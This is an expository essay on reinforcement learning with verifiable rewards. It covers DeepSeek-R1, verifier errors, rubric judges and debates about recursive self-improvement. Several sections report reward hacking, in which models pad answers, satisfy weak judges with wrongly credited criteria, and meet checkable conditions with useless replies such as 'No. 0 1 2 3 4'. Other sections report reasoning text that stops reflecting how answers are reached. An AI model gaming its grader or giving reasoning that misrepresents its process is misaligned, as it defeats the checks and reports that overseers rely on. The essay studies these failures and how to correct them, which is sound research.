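| Sampling without training | What the base model's own preferences can deliver | Whether a poor result is the fault of the model or the sampler |
| Borrowed tokens | Where in an answer the gain arises | Whether the trained model's choices were available to the base model |
| Synthetic tasks | Skills the model practised together from skills it practised apart | Whether large models trained on ordinary text behave the same way |

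The strongest test would combine several of these designs. It would use a base model with public training data, problems written after that data was collected, and a check on the reasoning as well as the answer. Researchers would also have to choose k, the number of attempts per problem, in advance, because people who disagree about whether a one-in-a-million solution counts as an existing ability can draw opposite conclusions from the same curve.

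## What a right-or-wrong score misses

RLVR's verifiers check only the final answer, so Wen and colleagues needed a language model to judge whether the reasoning behind it was sound. Verifiers also misjudge some answers, and many useful tasks have no answer that a program can check.

### How a program checks an answer

A verifier for mathematics first has to find the answer in the model's text. *DeepSeek-R1* describes requiring a fixed format for this, such as a box around the final answer. The verifier then compares the answer with the reference. This is easy for whole numbers, such as AIME answers, but harder for expressions, which people can write in many ways. Plesner and colleagues point out that a program that compares text would reject 1/e² − 1/6 if the reference answer is (6 − e²)/(6e²), although the two are equal. Programs that do the algebra are better, but they can still reject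 correct answers.

Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem but can reward lucky guesses. DeepSeek's 22,000 science questions had four to eight options each. If a model guesses blindly among four options, about 4 of its 16 answers to a question will be right, and GRPO will reinforce them as strongly as sound solutions.

For code, the verifier runs the program on test inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. The tests cover only some of the possible inputs, so an incorrect program can pass. For example, if the task is to square a number and the tests use only 0 and 2, a program that doubles its input passes both.

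Good tests take work to build. DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, two programming-contest sites that don't publish their original tests. It had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generate inputs, including very large ones meant to make slow solutions run out of time. DeepSeek then ran submissions known to be correct and threw out any test they failed. From the rest, it kept tests that caught flaws in incorrect submissions. This procedure needs solutions already sorted into right and wrong, which a new kind of task usually lacks.

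Some answers can be checked, but only slowly. DeepSeek says that long evaluation times kept it from applying large-scale reinforcement learning to software engineering, and that R1 improved little over V3 on those tasks. Other tasks have no reference answer to compare a response with. DeepSeek left proofs out of training, and it also names writing as a task for which a reliable reward is hard to construct.

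Rule-based checking doesn't naturally extend to open-ended questions in fields such as chemistry, healthcare, engineering, law, biology, business and economics. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this limit to the fields as a whole, which is a little too broad, since DeepSeek trained on chemistry and biology by using only multiple-choice questions.

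Zhou and colleagues propose VeriFree, a method that needs no verifier. The model writes its reasoning, VeriFree inserts the reference answer after it, and the reward is the probability that the model gives to that answer. If the reasoning ends with 7 apples and the right answer is 6, the probability is low and so is the reward. When only one string counts as correct, this gives the same average reward as checking the model's own answer, with less random variation.

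On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, VeriFree raised a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 base model from 33.3% to 46.9%, and training with a language model as verifier raised it to 47.0%. The mathematics score rose from 38.9% to 64.1%, but the law score rose only from 17.3% to 20.0%, perhaps because a small model has little legal knowledge for the training to bring out. VeriFree still needs a reference answer for every question, so it helps when answers are hard to compare, but not when a question has no agreed answer.

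### How much error training tolerates

Plesner and colleagues deliberately added verifier errors to measure their effect. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems with three tests each, and with some probability reversed every test result for a whole group of answers. They then scored the trained models on 90 other problems using correct tests.

Without added errors, the model averaged 0.890 over two late checks. With 5% to 20% of groups reversed, it stayed within 1 percentage point of that. The loss was 1.4 points at 25% and 2.0 points at 30%, and performance dropped sharply once 40% or more were reversed. These figures are imprecise. With 20% reversed, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

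The arithmetic of GRPO explains much of this tolerance. Reversing every reward in a group turns each advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p)·A. It keeps the correct sign at 20%, where it is 60% as large as with a correct verifier, and at 30%, where it is 40% as large, but it falls to zero at 50%.

Errors on individual answers do more damage even when the error rate is the same. The table gives the best scores Plesner and colleagues recorded with a 10% error rate.

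| What the errors reverse | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for the whole group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for a single answer | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Single results | 0.854 | 0.875 |

When only one of a group of 16 answers to a hard question is right and each verdict independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the verifier will accept 1.5 wrong answers on average, so accepted wrong answers will often outnumber the right one. If errors instead reverse all of a group's verdicts together, the right answer will still be the only one accepted in 90% of groups. Most rows come from only one to three runs per model, so the smaller differences could be chance.

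The main limitation is that Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a question came up. A real verifier tends to make the same mistake on the same kind of answer, and averaging over many samples won't remove that. If it always rejects a certain way of writing fractions, the model will probably learn to write them differently, which does little harm. But if it always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the model will learn to produce that kind. Zhu and Kang argue in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) that even random errors hurt performance.

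Plesner and colleagues studied more realistic errors by replacing the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-weight judge, the trained model's score peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-weight judge, it peaked at 0.704 early in training, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges recognized over 90% of the correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. The model seems to have learned to satisfy the smaller judge, though the team ran each judge only once and measured the model's score and the judge's scores on different problems.

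### Raising the score without doing the task

Reward hacking means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The padding that Yeo and colleagues found under their length-based reward is a mild case.

In the last stage of R1's training, DeepSeek used a learned model of helpfulness as part of the reward. It had trained that model on 66,000 pairs of responses, matched in length so that the model wouldn't simply favour long answers. A graph in *DeepSeek-R1* shows the learned reward rising during training while performance on Codeforces problems falls. To limit this, DeepSeek used the learned reward only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps.

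The graph is only suggestive because it compares a score for helpfulness in chat with results on programming contests. Training on chat could reduce programming skill even if the helpfulness model had no flaws to exploit. A cleaner test would judge the same responses twice, once with the reward used in training and once with a better measure.

#### Rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for judging answers to one question. A criterion might be a fact that a good answer should state. A judge model decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight. Rubrics can extend reinforcement learning to medical or scientific questions with no single right answer.

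The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training iterations, they found the criteria the judge had newly credited and had three stronger models check those credits. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it.

| Judge used in training | Subject | Agreement with the three models before training | Share of new credits that were wrong |
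|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no trend |

Judging errors are probably overrepresented among newly credited criteria even when a model isn't learning to exploit anything, because an error is one way for a criterion to become newly credited. The starting levels are therefore weak evidence of hacking. The increase under the weak judge is stronger evidence, and it was about as large when the team trained models with 14 and 32 billion weights. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

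Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly awarded credits by cause. In 36.0%, the response met only part of a criterion, as when the rubric asks for a drug and its dose and the response names only the drug. In 34.6%, the judge treated something unstated as if the response had said it. In 29.4%, the judge accepted something merely close to the criterion. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, in nearly the same proportions.

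Better judging also can't fix a rubric that leaves something out. Even after training with the strong judge, judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model, while judges rating responses without rubrics preferred the original model. The trained model's responses were more complete but less factually correct, relevant and concise. Most of the criteria were about whether a response included something, and adding material is an easy way to meet such criteria.

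#### Instructions that a program can check

A verifier can make no errors and still reward poor answers. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, studied requests with an extra condition that a program can check, such as a word limit. In one example, the answer had to contain exactly five numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and got full credit. Judge models rated that reply 2.00 out of 10 as an answer to the request, compared with 9.33 for the same model's reply when the request came without the condition.

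Yoon and colleagues then used the checking program as the reward for five model set-ups with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. On average, the score for meeting conditions rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, but the rated quality of the answers fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

They explain the fall with Bayes' rule. For a request x, a condition c and a response y,

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) · p(y | x)

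The first factor on the right is the chance that the response meets the condition. The second is how likely the response would be as a reply to the request alone. The program's reward depends only on the first factor, so training can lower the second to raise the first.

Rewarding the second factor directly made the models write repetitive, predictable text, which is highly probable but no better as an answer. To prevent this, the team has the model write one reply with the condition and one without it before training, then calculates how likely each is as a reply to the request alone. A new response earns a small bonus if it meets at least one condition and its likelihood falls between those two values. It earns nothing if its likelihood is above the higher one.

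With this correction, quality stayed at 4.59, but the score for meeting conditions reached only 34.64. The method lost more than half of the gain from the uncorrected reward. Some of that lost gain was presumably worthless, since it came from replies like the five numbers. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated the quality, and it may also miss some flaws. On three other tests of instruction following, the corrected models beat their starting points in 40 of 45 comparisons, while the uncorrected models did so in 14 of 45.

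### What the score leaves free in the reasoning

A solution gets the same right-or-wrong score whether it is written in English, Chinese or a mixture of both. R1-Zero mixed the two, which DeepSeek attributes to pretraining text that was mostly in those languages. To fix this in R1, DeepSeek rewarded reasoning in the intended language.

DeepSeek tested this reward on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model that also mixed languages, not on R1-Zero. Without the reward, the model's language became steadily less consistent during reinforcement learning. With it, consistency stayed stable, mathematics scores were about the same, and coding scores fell slightly. The small drop could mean that mixing languages helps a little, or that any second reward competes with accuracy. One experiment on a small model isn't enough to tell which.

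People selected for other features that make R1 readable. When DeepSeek assembled the 800,000 examples for R1's later imitation stage, it removed chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

Researchers have also reported unfamiliar wording in the reasoning of later models, though odd words alone don't show that outcome rewards caused them.

A chain of thought can be legible and still have little to do with the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) developed two measures of this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. To measure the first, causal importance, they cut the chain of thought short at every token, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its eventual answer with the probability after the full chain. A value near zero means the model would have given the same answer without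 the reasoning.

The second, sufficiency, tests whether the reasoning makes sense by itself. The team removed the answer from the chain of thought and asked GPT-4o-mini to work it out from the remaining reasoning twice, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if both attempts give the same answer.

Yu and colleagues used right-or-wrong rewards to train an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights separately on 40 kinds of puzzle. The reasoning's causal importance fell on 19 kinds and its sufficiency fell on 17. On matrix puzzles, for example, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate results. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points.

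Causal importance can be low even when some of the reasoning was necessary. If a model solves a problem in the first tenth of its chain of thought and spends the rest checking, cutting the chain anywhere after the first tenth won't change the answer, so the measure can't be much above 0.1. But the team also trained the model to answer the same puzzles without any reasoning. Where both measures had ended up low, it did about as well as it had with reasoning, or better. On those puzzles the model didn't need the text, and the reward gave it no incentive to keep the text meaningful.

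A small model could solve the puzzles without writing anything down, so they are very different from olympiad problems. The results are best read as a warning about easy tasks. The measures at the end of training also correlated with those at the start (0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency), so the starting model matters here too.

Training first on a small set of good worked solutions raised both measures, and they kept rising during the reinforcement learning that followed. Adding the two measures to the reward also raised them, without needing worked solutions or reducing accuracy.

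Readers should treat the reasoning of a model trained this way as text that helped earn a reward, and it may not be a full account of how the model reached its answer.

### Judging the reasoning again

DeepSeek gave up on rewarding individual reasoning steps when it built R1-Zero, and most early RLVR work also did not score the reasoning. By the end of 2025, DeepSeek was rewarding models for the quality of their reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) give two reasons in *DeepSeekMath-V2*: a right answer can come from faulty reasoning, and a proof has no final answer to compare. They report that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and accept wrong proofs as valid.

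The researchers first trained a language model to verify proofs. They generated proofs for 17,503 contest problems and had mathematicians grade a sample: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. The model then learned to write a critique of each proof and grade it. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its grade and the mathematician's.

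Rewarding a model only for giving a proof the right grade has the same weakness as rewarding it only for reaching the right answer to a problem. The model could grade a bad proof correctly while inventing errors in it. So the team trained a second model to check whether the errors named in a critique exist and justify the grade, and multiplied the reward by that model's score. The average quality of the critiques, as scored by this same second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed as accurate as before.

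The team then trained a model to write proofs, with the verifier's grade as the main reward. The model also had to grade its own proof, and the total reward was

0.76 · (proof's grade) + 0.24 · (accuracy of the self-grade) · (quality of the self-critique)

The table shows what this pays if the self-critique gets full marks for quality.

| Verifier's grade | Model's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
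| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model always earns a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, and the highest reward for fixing it. This scheme is designed to encourage self-checking, whereas R1-Zero was rewarded for checking only when it led to a right answer.

Training against a model's verdict encourages the exploitation that Mahmoud and colleagues measured. To counter this, Shao and colleagues updated the verifier as the proofs improved. They ran it many times on each new proof, kept the criticisms that a second check confirmed, and trained it on the resulting labels. The last two rounds used no human labelling.

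Mathematicians graded the final model's best proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's grades. They judged that it had solved 5 of the 6 problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, against 90 for the best human. The olympiad is the better test because solutions to the Putnam problems had been available for most of a year. Reaching these scores took a lot of computation, since the search began with 64 proofs per problem and 64 critiques of each. The team's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems is weaker evidence because its own verifier graded the proofs.

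I think this work shows the limits of outcome rewards more than it weakens the case for them. Shao and colleagues credit final-answer rewards with taking models from poor scores to near the maximum on contests like AIME within a year. Such rewards work well where a program can easily check the result and unsound reasoning rarely leads to a correct one. But their weakness on proofs is evidence against the stronger claim that a model trained on right answers will learn to reason rigorously in general.

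DeepSeekMath-V2 also returns only partly to judging reasoning. Its verifier reads the whole proof but gives one grade at the end, which GRPO spreads over every token as before, so individual steps are not rewarded separately. The bigger change is in what people had to supply. R1-Zero's verifier needed reference answers, while DeepSeekMath-V2's needed mathematicians to grade proofs, and then critiques of proofs, before any of the labelling could be automated.

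## What the case shows about improving AI without understanding trained weights

DeepSeek improved R1-Zero without knowing what its individual weights did. This is relevant to an older argument that progress in AI will slow because intelligent systems are too complicated to understand.

### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review. The essay was a response to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected ever smarter machines to surpass all human abilities by about 2045. In passages quoted on the web page *Existential risk from AI*, Allen and Greaves claim that nobody can write the software for such machines without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. They add that the further scientists get into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the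 more complicated their theories become. They call this the complexity brake.

Their main example is the brain. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their remark that the brain's structure gets harder to understand as scientists learn more, because closer study keeps revealing more variation. They also compare the problem to simulating a bird in flight, an analogy that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats. The programmer would need to know how the bird's parts work together, as well as have a complete diagram of its anatomy.

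AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks the argument into premises. There are three ways to get the software: understand the brain, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expect all three to take too long, and they argue that the complexity brake slows building from scratch too. AI Impacts concludes that their essay offers too little evidence to judge these claims, since nobody had comparable measures of progress in either field.

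Gwern quotes a numerical version of a similar idea from the technology writer Ramez Naam, who supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. Under that assumption, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

That figure is too pessimistic on its own assumptions, because the team managed to build something twice as intelligent as itself. If the AI gets the same return on its effort, its doubled effort makes the successor √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as the AI. Later generations gain less each time, and the series levels off at four times the team's intelligence. If difficulty grows with the power 1.5 instead of 2, the ceiling is eight times the team's intelligence, and with the power 1.1 it is about 2,000 times. Nobody has measured the power, and intelligence may not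 be a quantity to which such a power applies. So the arithmetic supports the idea of a brake but gives almost no indication of how strong it is.

A trained language model poses the same problem as the brain because it consists of billions of unlabeled numbers. If an AI system had to understand its own weights before it could design a better successor, each larger successor might be harder to improve than the last. *Recursive self-improvement is an incoherent idea* (2026), a post on the blog New Savanna, makes this case. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, wrote most of the text in conversation with the blogger, so the post has only as much authority as its arguments. The post claims that a model looking at its own weights would find nothing it could read as a concept or an intention, whereas a programmer looking at code finds names, logic and structure.

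The post also cites Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and concludes that no system can fully analyse itself. This inference is weak because improving a model only requires finding a change that makes it better, not proving every truth about it, and one model can study another or a copy of itself. The point about unreadable weights doesn't depend on Gödel.

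### A counterexample

Replies to Allen and Greaves came quickly. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that people can scan and simulate systems that they don't understand. He had copying in mind. R1-Zero supports a similar reply without copying anything:

1. Outcome-only reinforcement learning produced a large gain in R1-Zero's ability.
2. Nobody understood the model's weights well enough to explain how it solved problems.
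3. So understanding a model's weights is not necessary for every large gain in ability.

The conclusion is modest. It denies only that such understanding is always required, and a single counterexample is enough for that.

R1-Zero's gain was large even on a cautious comparison. Its rise on AIME partly reflects how badly base models answer questions, but it also scored twice as high as DeepSeek's conventionally trained chatbot on the Chinese math olympiad, an exam newer than the base model's pretraining data. Whether training created the ability or amplified it matters little here, because a model that solves a problem once in fifty attempts is of little use to someone who needs the answer. People who define ability as whatever a base model can produce in thousands of attempts would call this a gain in performance, and would limit the conclusion to performance.

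The claim that nobody understood the weights also holds up. DeepSeek developed its recipe by comparing scores and reading solutions. The training algorithm did use the weights, through a procedure called backpropagation, which calculates how much a tiny increase in each weight would change the probability of a sampled answer. Testing the 671 billion weights one at a time would take about as many runs of the model, while backpropagation calculates all the figures together with a few times the computation of one run. Each figure gives the direction in which to move one weight, but it is valid only for a small step and doesn't describe what the weight is for.

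So a computer can use complete information about the weights without anyone, human or machine, understanding them the way a programmer understands code. The New Savanna post accepts that a search which tries variations and keeps the better ones can improve a system, provided that people set the criterion. It calls this "blind variation plus selection". RLVR closely resembles such a search, though the gradient makes it less blind. R1-Zero therefore doesn't refute the post, which denies only that a model could improve itself by insight into its own workings. But the run does show how much training can achieve without that insight.

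The case counts more heavily against Allen and Greaves, who thought that people needed a theory of cognition to create the software. People at DeepSeek wrote the training code, but training set the weights that hold the problem-solving ability. Earlier language models had already learned to translate and summarize through pretraining, without their developers having a theory of either. R1-Zero is a cleaner example because the extra signal was so small, a single verdict on each finished answer. Allen and Greaves's forecast could still turn out right, since a machine with all human abilities may need advances that neither pretraining nor RLVR can provide.

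### What the designers did understand

DeepSeek's researchers knew a good deal about training. They avoided learned judges and loosened the clipping because of how they had seen models behave in training. *DeepSeek-R1* credits Zhibin Gou with proposing the unusually loose clipping and lists separate teams for mathematics, code and other data. Liu and colleagues found the length bias in GRPO by working through the algebra of the update formula, which required no knowledge of any particular weight.

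This kind of knowledge is about what a training procedure does to a model's behaviour. People can get it from equations, small experiments and graphs, but it is far from complete. For example, DeepSeek did not foresee that its recipe would fail on its early small models.

An AI system trying to improve its successor could work from the same material. Scientific American points out that a current model could in principle read its own documentation, logs and code and propose changes faster than any engineering team. Training code is ordinary software, and the weights are more like compiler output, which programmers seldom read. AI would most likely improve AI by working on the code, so the objection that a model can't read its own weights doesn't rule this out.

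The complexity brake can still apply to training itself. Nathan Lambert, the first author of *Tülu 3*, argues this in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), and it is a better sceptical argument than the one about weights. He takes recursive self-improvement to require a closed loop in which models build models, bigger improvements with each generation, and no loss of efficiency. He expects friction to prevent all three. He thinks models will become central to AI development, but that progress will be closer to linear than exponential.

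Much of the friction comes from having to improve many things at once. An AI agent can lower one error measure by trying variations, and Lambert cites Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, a project that lets agents do this directly on the hardware. But people don't always find a model with a lower error more useful. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. For example, R1-Zero's mathematics scores rose sharply while its ability to follow instructions got worse.

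Lambert also quotes a claim, from a summary of Allen's argument, that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900 and have fallen since. This is poor evidence about AI, since patent counts also depend on law and business practice. Lambert bases his case on his experience of training models, which makes it informed but hard for outsiders to check.

### From one gain to continuing gains

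The modest conclusion leaves open whether gains like R1-Zero's will continue and whether AI systems could produce them without people, and there are serious reasons to doubt both.

R1-Zero's gain may have come from drawing out what the base model had already learned in pretraining, which could be done only once. DeepSeek says that the mathematics and code in the pretraining text enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could then pick out the good ones. The evidence from small models fits this, since using roughly 50 times as much computing power on the same 4-billion-weight base model produced almost no further improvement.

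The best reply is that the base model's store of abilities can grow. The same training recipe has more to draw on when the base model is stronger, and solutions from one run can go into the pretraining of the next model, as reasoning traces did in OLMo-3's mid-training. A 32-billion-weight Qwen model that DeepSeek trained did much better on AIME after imitating solutions prepared with R1's help than after its own reinforcement learning. So each generation can start from roughly where the last one finished.

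However, this passes on existing ability, and the next run still has to add something. Lambert describes recent progress as a series of curves that rise steeply and then flatten, with bigger models in 2023, long reasoning by 2025 and now the automation of AI companies' own work. On this view, progress continues as long as someone finds the next curve. People found one such curve when they discovered reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

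#### Tasks with a checkable result

RLVR also needs tasks that a program can check, and a verifier alone may not be enough. A program can check the factors of a 600-digit number almost instantly, but a model that guesses will never find them, so every attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing from GRPO. *DeepSeek-R1* therefore goes too far when it ends by forecasting that the method could solve any task a verifier can evaluate, however hard for humans.

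DeepSeek's optimism has some support, because quite a lot of AI development has a checkable result that a model can approach in small steps. Engineers can measure whether a program runs faster, whether an error rate falls, or whether a trained model passes more tests. Lambert grants that in reinforcement learning the training environments can often also serve as the evaluation, but he doubts that getting better at such tasks will make models better at designing experiments or building other models.

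#### The price of a verdict

Checking a training recipe properly means training a model with it. Suppose a laboratory used RLVR to teach a model to design recipes, and rewarded a recipe if the resulting model scored above a set threshold on an exam. R1-Zero's training run cost $202,000, and at that price a group of 16 attempts at one question would cost $3.2 million. R1-Zero's training used 332,800 such groups, which would cost more than $1 trillion.

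If each experiment cost about $30, as TinyZero's did, the total would fall to about $160 million, which a large company could afford. But cheap experiments can give misleading results. DeepSeek's recipe failed on the company's small models and worked on its largest one, so a model that learned only from small runs might have learned to avoid it.

The computation required rules out one way of automating research, but other ways need less. An agent can learn to program and analyse data on ordinary checkable tasks, then run a few well-chosen experiments, much as a human researcher does. Reducing the number of training steps, as *Open-Reasoner-Zero* did, would also help.

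#### Improvement without recursion

The last objection is that R1-Zero is only one case, which is true. It disproves the claim that understanding trained weights is always necessary to improve AI, but it can't establish a trend.

The R1-Zero run is also not an example of recursive self-improvement, in which a system gets better at improving AI. R1-Zero got better at exam questions, but it was much worse at editing code than DeepSeek's earlier chatbot, so it would probably have been less help to the engineers preparing the next run. DeepSeek calls the run "self-evolution", which claims too much, because people designed the procedure that changed the weights and raised the length limit when the procedure needed adjusting partway through.

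### Which human inputs AI can now supply

People supplied R1-Zero's problems, its checks and the experiments behind its recipe. One way to find out how far AI could improve AI is to ask which of these a model could provide. Huang asks much the same question in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, where he describes a feedback loop that may be weak, partial and closely supervised and considers which parts of AI development still need humans. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey systems that already take part in their own improvement. Some revise their answers or the software around them, some train on data they generate, and a growing number carry out AI research.

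#### Problems

*Absolute Zero* (2025), by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, uses no collected problems. One model both sets the tasks and solves them. Each task consists of a short Python program, an input and an output, with one part missing. The model has to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Running the program checks the answer, so nobody has to supply a reference solution.

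The model also earns a reward for the tasks it sets:

reward for a task = 1 − (share of attempts that solve it), or 0 if no attempt does

If one attempt in eight succeeds, the task earns 0.875. It earns 0.5 if half succeed, and nothing if all succeed or all fail. The reward therefore favours tasks at the edge of the model's ability, where some attempts succeed and others fail, giving the solver something to learn from.

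Zhao's team began with a single program that returns its input. Training on programs alone improved a 7-billion-weight coding model at both programming and mathematics. This is good evidence that people needn't write the problems, but weaker evidence that the method can do without people, because the base model had learned from human code and mathematics, and the researchers chose the three kinds of task, the reward formula and the programming language. The method also depends on an interpreter that gives the right verdict every time, and few subjects have an equivalent.

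#### Tests and training environments

Models have also begun to help check answers, extending standards that people provided. An earlier DeepSeek model helped write the tests for R1's programming problems, with human submissions as a guide, and DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to grade proofs by training on mathematicians' grades.

A software engineering task needs a working environment that includes a project, a fault and tests that reveal the fault. *SWE-smith* (2025), by John Yang and colleagues, produces such tasks in bulk. It uses a language model and simple programs to introduce bugs into working open-source projects, and keeps the changes that make existing tests fail. The method reuses human work, since people had already written the projects and most of the tests for their own purposes. A model that invents the project, the fault and the tests together could do without that work, but if it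 misunderstood the correct behaviour, its tests could contain the same mistake.

#### Running the experiments

The largest claims about automated research come from the companies that sell the models. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports on a blog post in which Anthropic published data suggesting that its models have sped up coding, debugging and research. According to Axios, the company warns that AI is beginning to change how AI gets built, but also says that full recursive self-improvement has not happened and is not guaranteed.

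Anthropic produced this evidence and has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Faster coding also doesn't necessarily make research better, since much of the difficulty is in deciding what to build and judging whether the results mean anything.

Lambert agrees that models are already automating engineering work, and he expects them to start running small experiments and choosing the settings for training runs. But he remembers similar hopes for AutoML, a field that tried to automate the search for better model designs. It generated great excitement during his doctoral studies, from 2017 to 2022, but never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not enough to replace the best researchers any time soon.

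#### Choosing what to try

It is harder to measure whether AI can choose good research directions, because a promising idea and a bad one can look alike on paper. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, compared 35 research agents and found that none keeps a single record of how an idea changed, what evidence changed it and why. They also ran a blind test with 26 pairs of research ideas, each pairing the idea that the researchers had carried out with an untested rewrite. A judge that read only the final text preferred the untested rewrite in ten pairs, and letting it look up related work didn't prevent this.

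That result matters for training, because a reward based on such a judge would teach a model to write attractive proposals. Running an experiment is a better test, but it takes time and money. Li and Chen suggest another source of training data. They would record real projects as they happen and have agents learn to predict the next step. Those records would come from human researchers, at least at first.

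Even if agents did most of the work, the remaining human part would limit the speed. Lambert illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If agents took over 80% of a project and did it ten times faster, the whole project would go about 3.6 times faster, and with infinitely fast agents it would go only five times faster. He adds that one researcher can direct three or four agents well, but few could direct 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He also expects similar agents to propose similar ideas, so each extra copy would add less.

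Those who expect faster progress reply that the human share of the work can shrink too, since models may learn to set tasks for other models. This is already happening in *Absolute Zero* with small Python programs, where checking an answer correctly takes almost no effort. Lambert expects people to keep deciding which projects get computing power, though he considers this a minor source of delay.

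Part of the disagreement is over what "recursive self-improvement" means. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows the subject on his weblog, uses the term for AI systems that help to train their successors, which has already begun. Lambert's definition requires a closed loop with gains that grow at each turn. That hasn't begun, and he doesn't expect it to in the next few years.
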